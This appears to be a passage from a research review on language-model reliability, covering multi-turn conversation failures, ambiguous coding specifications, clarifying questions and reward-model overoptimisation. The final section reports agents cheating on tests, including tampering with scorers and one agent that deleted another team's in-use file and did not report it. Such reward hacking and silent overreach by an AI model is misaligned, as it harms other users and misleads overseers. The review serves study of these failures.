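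The average change was small because large gains and losses partly cancelled out. Scores for tool calls rose by 0.22, while scores for programs fell by 0.13, probably because an early draft of a program contains useful work. On tasks scored right or wrong, half of the conversations that had failed now succeeded, and 15% of those that had succeeded now failed.

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements were probably luck, because when they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 72% came out the same way each time. A reply's position in the conversation did little to predict whether replacing it would help. Reliance on earlier answers therefore causes failures but only partly explains them, and no known method identifies the harmful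 reply in advance.

### Restating the instruction

Laban and colleagues tried two fixes on the four tasks scored right or wrong. In "snowball", each message repeats all the earlier pieces of the instructions. In "recap", a final message tells the model that its earlier answers were wrong and lists every piece again.

| | Full instruction | All pieces at once | One piece per turn | Snowball | Recap |
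|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

Recap recovered 44% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o. Snowball recovered 31% and 18%, respectively. The paper reports snowball's benefit as 15–20%, which matches only the GPT-4o result. Snowball is more practical, because recap requires knowing which message will be the last, and nobody knows that in a real conversation.

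Recap is more informative about the cause. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when given the pieces in a fresh conversation, but only 76.6 when Recap's final message repeated them with the old conversation still in the input. The earlier conversation therefore lowers the score even when the model has just received everything it needs. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, found something similar when users revised their requests. Giving the model the correct final version raised scores, but they stayed below those for a single message.

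Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model for a summary of everything they have requested, then start a new conversation from that summary. This works better than warning the model that details might be missing and that it could ask for them, which raised GPT-4o's average score by only about one point.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) automated the fresh start by having a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete request. The model doing the work receives only that request. For GPT-5.2, this raised the average score on the same four tasks from 48.5 to 72.6, compared with 91 for full instructions.

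Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models cannot close the gap, because the conversation lacks information about what the user wants. This explanation doesn't fit the experiment, because every piece of the instructions has normally arrived by the last turn, and the same pieces are enough when they come in one message. It may be true of many real conversations.

### Simulated users and real ones

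A language model playing the user may not behave like a real user. Laban and colleagues call their experiment a stress test and believe it understates the problem, partly because their simulated user always supplies every detail in the end. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this in *Flipping the Dialogue*. They trained a small model on about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations to write the way users do. In coding and arithmetic conversations, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4% when the small model did.

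But simulation can also exaggerate the problem. A person can correct a model's wrong guess at once, but the simulated user tends not to, as Liu and colleagues point out. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer service tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, which should make a task easier, but objected less when something went wrong, which gives the agent fewer chances to recover.

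*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulation may be more dependable for comparing models. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), ratings from simulated users with detailed personal profiles correlated at about 0.7 with human judgements.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) also found a decline, using patients' real follow-up questions. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. The follow-up questions may be harder, so these figures don't isolate the effect of conversation. The tests with divided instructions are good evidence that models handle scattered information badly, but they can't show how often models fail in real conversations.

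### What single-message scores could predict

Single-message tests were poor predictors of which models would be reliable in conversation. When models received the full instructions in one message, stronger models were generally more reliable, with unreliability ranging from 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 49 for Llama 3.1 8B. In conversation, all 15 models scored between 44 and 63. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50, slightly worse than OLMo-2-13B, one of the weakest models in the study.

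The average loss was more consistent across models. Each model kept between 50% and 66% of its full-instruction score, with a mean of 61%. Someone who had tested a few of these models could have predicted that the next would keep roughly 60% and been close. This rule was found in hindsight, but newer models provide a rough test of it.

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a retest by Laban's team in which newer models lost 33% on average, keeping 67%. Liu and colleagues used four of the six tasks and revealed the pieces in a logical order. In their experiment, GPT-5.2 kept 53% and DeepSeek-V3.2 kept 64%. The rule therefore held approximately for new models on familiar tasks. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Grok 4.5 scored highest on full instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least, 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-14B lost the most,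 0.224.

The rule is much worse at predicting results for a single task. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 84% of its score on captions but only 37% on tool calls, where the weaker Command A kept 73%. On translation, which Laban and colleagues added as a seventh task, GPT-4o's score did not drop, probably because it could translate each new sentence without revising the earlier ones. They suggest that scores drop most when the model must produce new content, the instruction has several requirements, and each new detail changes the whole answer. A developer could check a task for these properties before running any model.

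Handa and Azad (2026) partly test this idea in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* They split 750 questions into pieces and gave ten models access to searchable documents. Each question had a short factual answer but required linking several facts. The average loss was only 11.7%, as expected if short answers suffer less. Unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude fell by 1.9 points.

However, this loss mostly had a different cause. The reworded questions made worse search queries, so on average the whole loss appeared even when the pieces arrived together in one message. Restating earlier pieces removed the loss entirely for some search methods but only partly for others.

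The models also differed more than in the original study. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest score on full questions and lost 5.4 points in conversation. Gemma-4-31B ranked fifth on full questions and lost only 0.7 points, although its unreliability nearly doubled. Llama-3.3-70B was 5.1 points ahead of Gemma on full questions but level with it in conversation, so a developer who chose Llama for its higher full-question score would have gained nothing in conversation.

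## Programs written from incomplete or ambiguous descriptions

In the conversation experiments, the model eventually received every detail, but when someone asks for a program in a single message, a missing detail may never arrive, and the model has to guess it or ask. The developer would like to know whether the description left something open before relying on the program. One popular method is to have the model write the program several times. The reasoning is that if the description fits several programs, the model should write different ones, and their disagreement can serve as a warning.

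*ClarifyGPT* (2023) was an early system of this kind. It compares how the programs behave and asks the user a question when they differ. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, gave the idea a mathematical basis. They define incoherence as the probability that two programs, written independently for the same description, produce different outputs on a random input. The error is the probability that one such program produces the wrong output. When two outputs differ, at least one is wrong, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the two programs' error rates. Therefore

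incoherence ≤ 2 × error.

If the programs disagree 30% of the time, the model must be wrong at least 15% of the time. The inequality gives no upper limit on error, because a model that always writes the same wrong program has an incoherence of zero and an error of 100%.

In tests of 16 models on two sets of short programming tasks, disagreement among ten programs identified about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors, with no false alarms. The theorem rules out false alarms only if each input has one correct output, because programs that disagree can both be right when the user would accept either of two results.

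### Agreement on the wrong program

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested whether unclear descriptions make a model's attempts disagree. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on MBPP (378 short Python problems), HumanEval (164 similar ones) and 182 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. Each model worked from the original descriptions and from deliberately underspecified versions. MBPP had three such versions, in which the description was ambiguous, left out a requirement or contradicted itself. Two programs counted as following the same interpretation if they gave the same output on every test input.

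The assumption held on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs disagreed 2.79 times as much on underspecified descriptions as on the originals. But for between 50% and 73% of the underspecified MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs written from the description followed the same interpretation, so a developer watching for disagreement would have seen none.

One of the original MBPP tasks, for example, asks for a function that finds the "maximum value" in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote a function that returns the largest number, whole or fractional, but the benchmark's tests show that the author wanted the largest whole number. Given 3, 7.5 and "apple", the model's function would return 7.5 instead of 3. Many human programmers would probably make the same guess, so there is little reason to expect the model to guess differently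 on a tenth attempt.

On 23% to 55% of the underspecified MBPP tasks, the model settled on a single interpretation that wasn't what the user meant, compared with 10% to 11% of the original tasks. For GPT-4.1-mini, agreement on one interpretation was only weak evidence that the interpretation was correct.

| Flaw in the description | Tasks with one interpretation in ten programs | Tasks with one interpretation that was wrong | Wrong share of the tasks with agreement |
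|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 50.3% | 23.0% | 46% |
| Incomplete | 56.1% | 32.3% | 58% |
| Contradictory | 57.1% | 49.7% | 87% |

The scoring in the last row is harsh, because a contradictory description contains two incompatible requirements and only the original one counts as correct. Ordinary programming mistakes also contribute to all three rows. The rate on the original tasks gives a rough idea of how much, although a few of those tasks, like the "maximum value" one, are underspecified too.

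The effect varied across other tasks. On HumanEval, underspecification multiplied the rate of wrong agreement by 1.07 to 3.67. On LiveCodeBench it made almost no difference, but the models already agreed on a wrong program for 18% to 32% of the original tasks. Results from MBPP would therefore have been a poor guide to the risk on LiveCodeBench. Descriptions in HumanEval and LiveCodeBench include sample inputs and outputs, which partly make up for missing details.

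### What repeated sampling can rule out

Suppose the model departs from its usual interpretation with probability ε each time it writes a program. Then k independent programs all follow that interpretation with probability (1 − ε)^k. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest ε that k agreeing programs leave open at 95% confidence:

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

When ten programs written for the same task all agree, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that the next one differs is 1 − 0.05^0.1, or 26%. With 25 agreeing programs the limit is 11%, and getting it below 10% takes 29. A limit of 1% takes about 300 programs per task, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost over $391 for one pass through MBPP with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten.

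The formula assumes that the programs are independent, but the published figures don't fit that assumption. On ambiguous MBPP descriptions, Qwen3-32B's programs all followed a single interpretation for 73.0% of tasks when it wrote ten programs per task, and for 23.8% when it wrote 25. If the programs were independent, the figure for 25 would be at least about 43%, no matter how the disagreement was distributed over the tasks. Either some of the programs resembled each other more than independent ones would, or the two counts are not comparable. If the programs did resemble each other more, ten agreeing programs are weaker evidence than the formula implies.

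Better sampling would not solve the main problem, because ε concerns what the model will write next, not what the user wants. If a model's first 300 attempts all return the largest number, the next very probably will too, even if the user wanted the largest whole number. This is called a common-cause error because the attempts share it through having the same source.

Asking questions whenever the programs disagree helps with only some of these errors. Richter and Papadakis simulated this with GPT-4.1-mini as the programmer and a second model, which had access to the intended program, as the user. The programmer kept asking until its programs agreed. On ambiguous MBPP tasks, its success rate rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well below the 75.8% with the original descriptions.

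On all of the remaining 48.7%, the programs finally agreed on something wrong, up from 23.0% before any questions. The questions removed the disagreement but not the error, partly because the model can only ask about differences between its own programs. If two wrong programs differ in how they treat an empty list, the model will ask about empty lists, even if it has misunderstood the whole task.

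### Requirements that nobody stated

Models often guess missing requirements correctly, which makes incomplete instructions look safer than they are. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied instructions that developers write once and use for many requests. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each set of instructions stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task, and the researchers used automatic checks to measure how often the outputs met each requirement, stated or not.

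In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The type of requirement helped predict whether a model would be this reliable. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, and 22.9% for those that apply only in some circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather. A developer could use this difference to decide which requirements to write down first.

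One version of a model may correctly guess a requirement that the prompt leaves out, and the next version may miss it. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. After an update, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the proportion for stated ones. For example, when the instructions didn't ask for output that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version.

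Models met each requirement less often when the instructions stated many of them, which limits how much stating everything can help. They met a single requirement 98.7% of the time, but with 19 requirements, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average and Llama 3.3 79.7%. If GPT-4o's failures were independent of each other, only about 5% of its outputs would satisfy all 19. Some requirements conflicted, but models met others less often for no apparent reason. For instance, GPT-4o's accuracy on using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%.

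An automatic search for the best subset of requirements to include in the instructions raised Llama 3.3's accuracy by 3.8% on average and shortened the instructions by more than 40%. It did this largely by leaving out requirements the model already met by default. The best subset therefore depends on the model, and the developer must repeat the search after a model update.

### What the request does not determine

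Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a limit that applies to every model, however large. Let X be the request and Y the output the user intends. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone sees the request. It is measurable in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits of that uncertainty which the request removes. The reliability ceiling is

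R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y).

The proof uses the data processing inequality, by which processing the request can lose information about the user's unstated intention but can't create any. The model produces its output only from the request and from random choices unrelated to that intention, so the output contains at most I(X;Y) bits of information about the intention.

Suppose a user has a list of numbers and text and wants one of four equally likely programs, which amounts to two bits of uncertainty. The programs return the largest number, the largest whole number, the longest piece of text and the piece of text that comes last alphabetically. A request for "the largest numeric value" rules out the two text programs and leaves one bit, so R* is 1/2. No model can do better than guess between the remaining two programs, and it will be right half the time.

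In this example the ceiling, R*, equals the best possible success rate, but the two usually differ because R* is a share of information. If the request had narrowed eight equally likely intentions to two, it would have provided two of the three bits needed to identify the right one. R* would then be 2/3, but the best guess would be right only half the time.

The highest possible success rate depends on the probability of the most likely remaining intention. If 90% of people who make a request want the largest number, a model that always returns it will succeed 90% of the time. Its attempts will also always agree, so the other 10% of users will get no warning.

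Developers rarely know how often people who make a given request want each possible result, so they can rarely use the theorem to forecast a success rate. The theorem is more useful for deciding what to fix. If the missing fact is in neither the request nor anything else available to the model, a bigger model will not supply it.

The limit also matters less when several answers are acceptable. If the user doesn't mind whether fractions count, both remaining programs are fine, so there is nothing left to guess. Majumdar allows for this by treating outputs as equivalent when they serve the same purpose, such as programs that pass the same tests. The paper also gives a minimum failure rate for when a given number of outputs would be acceptable, but it is too loose to help here. For the four-program example with one acceptable answer, it gives a minimum of zero, when the true minimum is one half.

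The ceiling applies to the request as written. Majumdar divides the gap below 1 into a part that more information could close and a subjective part that has no fixed answer. In the example, more information could close the whole gap. If the model responds with the question "Should fractions count?", the answer supplies the missing bit and raises the ceiling from 1/2 to 1.

### Whether models ask

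Ambiguous wording is easier to notice than missing information. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, give the example of a task asking for "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. A careful reader can find both readings in the text. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that missing information leaves no such trace, so a model can silently assume a value and answer with confidence.

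A model's programming skill is a poor guide to whether it will ask clarifying questions. Fang and colleagues tested six models on 419 programming tasks from which they had deleted one to three details. Models that programmed well did not necessarily ask good questions, and extra reasoning improved the programs but barely helped the models find ambiguities. Performance fell sharply as tasks became more ambiguous.

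*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gave four models a tool for asking a simulated person questions. Each task had three to five gaps, many of which the model could find only after starting work, and it had to resolve all of them to succeed. The scores below are pass@3, which counts a task as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| | All information supplied | Model must decide when to ask |
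|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 86–91% | 5–39% |
| Changes to existing software | 67–85% | 1–9% |

On the software tasks, no model found more than 37% of the gaps. The scores measure how badly models judge when to ask. They don't show how often this ruins ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues discarded tasks from the benchmark that models could solve without asking.

The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees, also affects how often the model asks questions. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a project, each worded in 32 ways. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in one harness and 10.5% in another. Across all five combinations of model and harness, the rate ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%.

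The wording of these instructions helped predict whether the agent would do what the user intended. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% did exactly what the user intended when the instruction named a unique target, compared with 8.6% when it used the vaguest references, such as "the old one". Anyone can check for a named target before the agent starts. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect shared systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Overall, agents acted on the wrong object or did more than necessary in 27% to 46% of runs. The paper's abstract gives 56% to 68%, but that is the share of runs in which the agent acted.

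In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar differences between harnesses with newer models. They ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, each with a complete description and six weakened ones. On the weakened descriptions, agents asked questions in about 9% to 11% of runs in three harnesses and in 27% in the fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with complete descriptions but came fourth and fifth with weakened ones. Nobody answered the agents' questions, which might have penalised models that stopped to ask, but the ranking stayed the same when Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have added.

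With complete descriptions, 76.5% of runs succeeded. When the description left out restrictions, such as which files were off limits, agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs but broke a restriction every time, so no run counted as a success. This result is partly a matter of definition, since an agent can hardly be expected to follow a rule it has never seen. Still, it shows that the share of finished tasks, which many benchmarks report, can stay the same while every result becomes unacceptable.

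Training can improve the timing and quality of questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models that were only prompted asked about every request or asked vague questions, while a small model trained to clarify did better than larger ones. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a trained model matched GPT-5's results on software tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The training by Trinh and colleagues also transferred between database queries and software, in both directions. Methods based on disagreement between programs remain a weaker option, since *ClarifyGPT* misses necessary questions when all the programs agree and, according to *CONTRA* (2026), also asks many unnecessary ones.

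Even when told to ask questions, models do not fully make up for an incomplete description. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 tasks from freelance software jobs worth at least $4,000 each. The agent could ask a simulated client unlimited questions, then had to build the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of tasks without asking questions, 49% after asking them and 75% when given the full requirements from the start, so asking questions closed about 62% of the gap. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the nine models after questioning the client, at 67%.

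Li and colleagues also had a separate copy of each agent answer questions about what the client wanted. Depending on the model, the software met a requirement 86% to 91% of the time when the copy's answer about it was correct, but only 34% to 68% of the time when the answer was incorrect. This kind of check can catch a misunderstanding that every attempt shares, because it compares the agent's interpretation with the client's instead of with the agent's other attempts. The check requires someone who knows the right answers, but a client could probably get much of the benefit by reading the agent's account of the requirements before the agent starts building.

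## A proxy score pushed too far

People who cannot fully describe what they want can often still tell a good result from a bad one. Developers therefore tend to replace an unclear goal with a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for what they want. For chat assistants, people compare pairs of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score outputs as those people would. For programs, the score may be the share of tests passed. Both scores leave things out. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) explains that a test suite checks only some of a program's requirements, and that a reward model reduces context-dependent preferences to a single number.

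Developers use the score to train a model or to choose among its outputs. At first this usually helps, because most low-scoring outputs are bad. With more training or stricter selection, more of the favoured outputs have mistakenly high scores. True quality can then fall while the score keeps rising. The stress here is the optimisation, so the breaking point is the amount of training or selection at which quality drops below what the user needs.

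### Keeping the best of n outputs

In best-of-n selection, a model produces n outputs for the same request and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Suppose a model can produce only three different outputs.

| Output | Probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score correctly puts A above B, but it puts C, a rare and poor output, above both. The system keeps B only if all n outputs are B, which has probability 0.49^n. It avoids C only if none of the n is C, which has probability 0.98^n. Expected quality therefore starts at C's 0.4, gains 0.5 when C is absent, and loses 0.3 when B is all there is:

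expected quality = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98^n − 0.3 × 0.49^n.

| n | Chance of keeping A | Chance of keeping C | Average proxy score | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 72% | 4% | 0.587 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 86% | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 82% | 18% | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 20 | 67% | 33% | 0.627 | 0.734 |
| 100 | 13% | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Quality peaks at n = 4, and from n = 19 onwards selection does worse than taking the first output. The average proxy score rises throughout, so it does not show the decline. An ordinary accuracy check would not reveal much either, because the score ranks two different outputs correctly 92% of the time.

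If C's score were 0.61 instead of 0.64, C would rank below A, and quality would rise steadily towards 0.9. Whether selection eventually does harm depends entirely on how the score ranks C, which the model produces only once in fifty attempts.

### The curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to turn this rise and fall into a formula that could make forecasts. They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. They also studied reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model itself towards higher-scoring outputs. With d as the square root of the divergence, their curves for the gain in true quality are

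best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d).

The constant α reflects how much early optimisation helps, and β reflects how fast the harm builds up. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), so anyone who knows both constants can calculate where to stop optimising.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted results well up to n = 60,000. This was a real forecast, but it covered a shorter range than the increase in n suggests, because the formula uses d, which rose only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

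The forecast covered more optimisation of the same kind, and it transferred to other conditions with mixed success. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so a developer could estimate them for an untested size, but they changed less regularly with the amount of the reward model's training data. The same divergence had different effects under the two methods, so knowing a safe amount for best-of-n doesn't help much in choosing one for reinforcement learning.

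Finding α and β requires true quality scores at several levels of optimisation. Gao and colleagues could generate as many scores as they wanted because they used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. A developer with real users has to pay people for those scores, and has to optimise the model part of the way towards the peak to get them.

The curve's general shape has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The curve had half the error of a simple quadratic, although it was fitted to existing results and not used to forecast new ones.

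Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation should depend on data. They assume that the true quality of possible responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If developers train the reward model on M comparisons and allow a divergence of at most K, the gain in quality is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

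where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), the data can't support any further gain. More data helps slowly. If p is 1, raising M from a thousand to a million raises this ceiling by only 38%.

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and much smaller reward models, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A developer knows the number of comparisons before optimisation begins, unlike α and β. The difficulty is p, which Aouad and colleagues treat as a stylised quantity. The divergence of best-of-n grows roughly with ln n, so the recommended n is roughly proportional to p × M. A developer who overestimates p by a factor of 1,000 will set n about 1,000 times too high. The formula also levels off where real quality may fall, so it indicates where gains run out but not how far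 quality then falls.

### A stopping rule based on an angle

The 2022 curves show a decline but not its cause. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation and derives a stopping rule from it. The theory covers small artificial worlds with a fixed list of situations and actions, such as a grid on which an agent walks to a goal.

Any way of behaving in such a world can be described by a list of numbers showing how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The total reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, and the weights give the direction in which changing the numbers raises the reward fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards disagree. If the angle is zero, they rank all behaviours identically.

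The possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces. Training starts inside it and moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward as long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees. When training reaches a face, it can't go any further in that direction, so it moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and this may lower the true reward.

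The stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction is then at an angle of at most φ + θ to the true reward's. The step can't do harm while φ + θ is at most 90 degrees, or equivalently, while cos φ ≥ sin θ. Training should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum. If the limit is 30 degrees, training stops when the proxy rises at less than half its fastest rate.

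Karwowski and colleagues tested this rule on 30,400 combinations of world, proxy and settings. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. With the rule it never did, as the theorem guarantees. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule stops as soon as any true reward within the limit could fall, and most of the time the actual true reward would have kept rising.

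The guarantee also fails if the real angle is larger than θ. Karwowski and colleagues knew the exact angle in their experiments because they had constructed both rewards. They suggest that developers could estimate it from the learning method and the amount of data, or from expensive expert judgements. This would be very hard for a language model, whose possible situations include every text it might read. Even in the experiments' small worlds, the exact calculation was infeasible and the researchers used an approximation. The geometry is a good explanation of why declines happen, but nobody can yet use it to set a stopping point for a commercial model.

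### How many times quality can turn

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) rely on less prior knowledge in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They argue that expected quality under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows, so it can only rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

If quality can peak only once, a developer can increase n until measured quality starts to fall, and stop there without missing a higher peak later. Khalaf and colleagues also give an equation for the peak and a program, HedgeTune, that solves it. For the three outputs above, setting the slope of the quality formula to zero gives n = 4.4, and 4 is indeed the best whole number.

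Solving the equation requires true quality scores for a sample of outputs. Khalaf and colleagues describe collecting them as a one-off calibration, perhaps using a stronger but more expensive judge. That is realistic for many tasks, but the method then measures the turning point instead of predicting it from data that is easier to obtain.

The theorem is also too broad as worded. It covers any true quality that is bounded and never negative, but under those conditions quality can change direction twice. Suppose the model above also produces a perfect output D once in 10,000 attempts, with C becoming less likely by the same amount, and the proxy scores D highest. Quality still peaks at n = 4 and then falls to about 0.42 near n = 255. After that, D starts to appear in the samples, and quality rises to 0.97 by n = 30,000. A developer who stopped at the first peak would miss this higher value,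 although reaching it requires generating thousands of outputs per request.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved a version that avoids this problem. They showed that the best-of-n curve can't have more turning points than a plot of the outputs' average true quality against their proxy-score rank, from lowest to highest. In the three-output example, this plot turns once, rising from 0.6 to 0.9 and then falling to 0.4. With D, it turns twice. Khalaf and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds whenever the plot has at most one turn. Checking this requires outputs of known quality, especially high-scoring ones.

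### When a flawed score does no harm

Khalaf and colleagues call reward hacking inevitable in the title of their theorem, yet one of their four shapes is a steady rise. Wahi gives the simplest example of a harmless imperfect score. If every output's score is too high by the same amount, the scores still rank the outputs correctly, so selecting harder on them can only help.

A score can also rise without any change in quality. Wahi reports a prompt change that raised an AI judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by adopting vocabulary that the judge tended to score highly. The system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

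Random errors are more realistic than a constant one, and their effect depends on how often very large ones occur. Gui and colleagues analyse a score that equals true quality, which has an upper limit, plus an error unrelated to it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, large ones are so rare that an extreme score is best explained by high quality, and expected quality keeps rising with n. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, in which large ones are more common, expected quality rises to a plateau.

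If the errors have still heavier tails, an extreme score is most likely an extreme error and carries almost no information about quality. The quality of the selected outputs then eventually returns to the average for unselected outputs. When errors are largest for the worst outputs, even normally distributed errors can push quality below that average.

Simulations with up to 512 outputs mostly matched these predictions. However, one of the heavy-tailed distributions was so close to normal that quality was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. To predict whether quality will rise, plateau or fall, a developer has to know how the score behaves at its most extreme values, where there is the least data.

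### Estimating the turning point from a checked sample

So Gui and colleagues also propose an audit that does not require knowing the type of error. A developer collects a pool of outputs for each question, checks which are correct, and sees whether the highest-scoring ones are correct less often than average. If they are, the developer uses the same pool to calculate which n gives the best results and caps n at that value.

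They tested this on public data with 13 reward models and five tasks, including mathematics, science questions and programming. Each question had 32 answers. For each combination of task and reward model, they used half of the data to choose the cap and the other half to measure its effect.

In 59 of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct at least as often as average. All six exceptions were in one programming task. Only one of them, with the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, clearly showed the classic rise and fall, in which accuracy peaked at n = 2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. In three others, accuracy fell from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1 points.

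In those six combinations, the cap raised accuracy on the other half of the data by an average of 9.2 points compared with always using 32 answers, so the forecast held on new questions. Over all 65, the average gain was less than one point because most combinations didn't need a cap. A simple measure of how often the score ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one identified the combinations at risk about as well as the forecast did, which is better than the three-output example suggests.

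The cap applies only to the task and reward model it came from, and small changes can move it. In another experiment, the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems in different formats. When it received the question and the answer, accuracy showed no clear decline. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was six points lower by n = 256. Accuracy also showed no clear decline when the input kept the usual format but hid the question, so the answer-only format may have contributed to the drop.

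Gui and colleagues also warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the pool. A flaw that affects only the top thousandth of outputs has little effect until n is around 1,000, so a pool of 32 can't rule it out. This is an example of how hard it is to forecast rare failures from limited testing.

### How often current agents cheat

An agent can exploit a proxy score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario,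 an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

The table gives rates for eight of the 20 models. Those for Claude and Grok come from the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
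| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The range is far too wide to be due to chance, but small differences at the top mean little because each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%.

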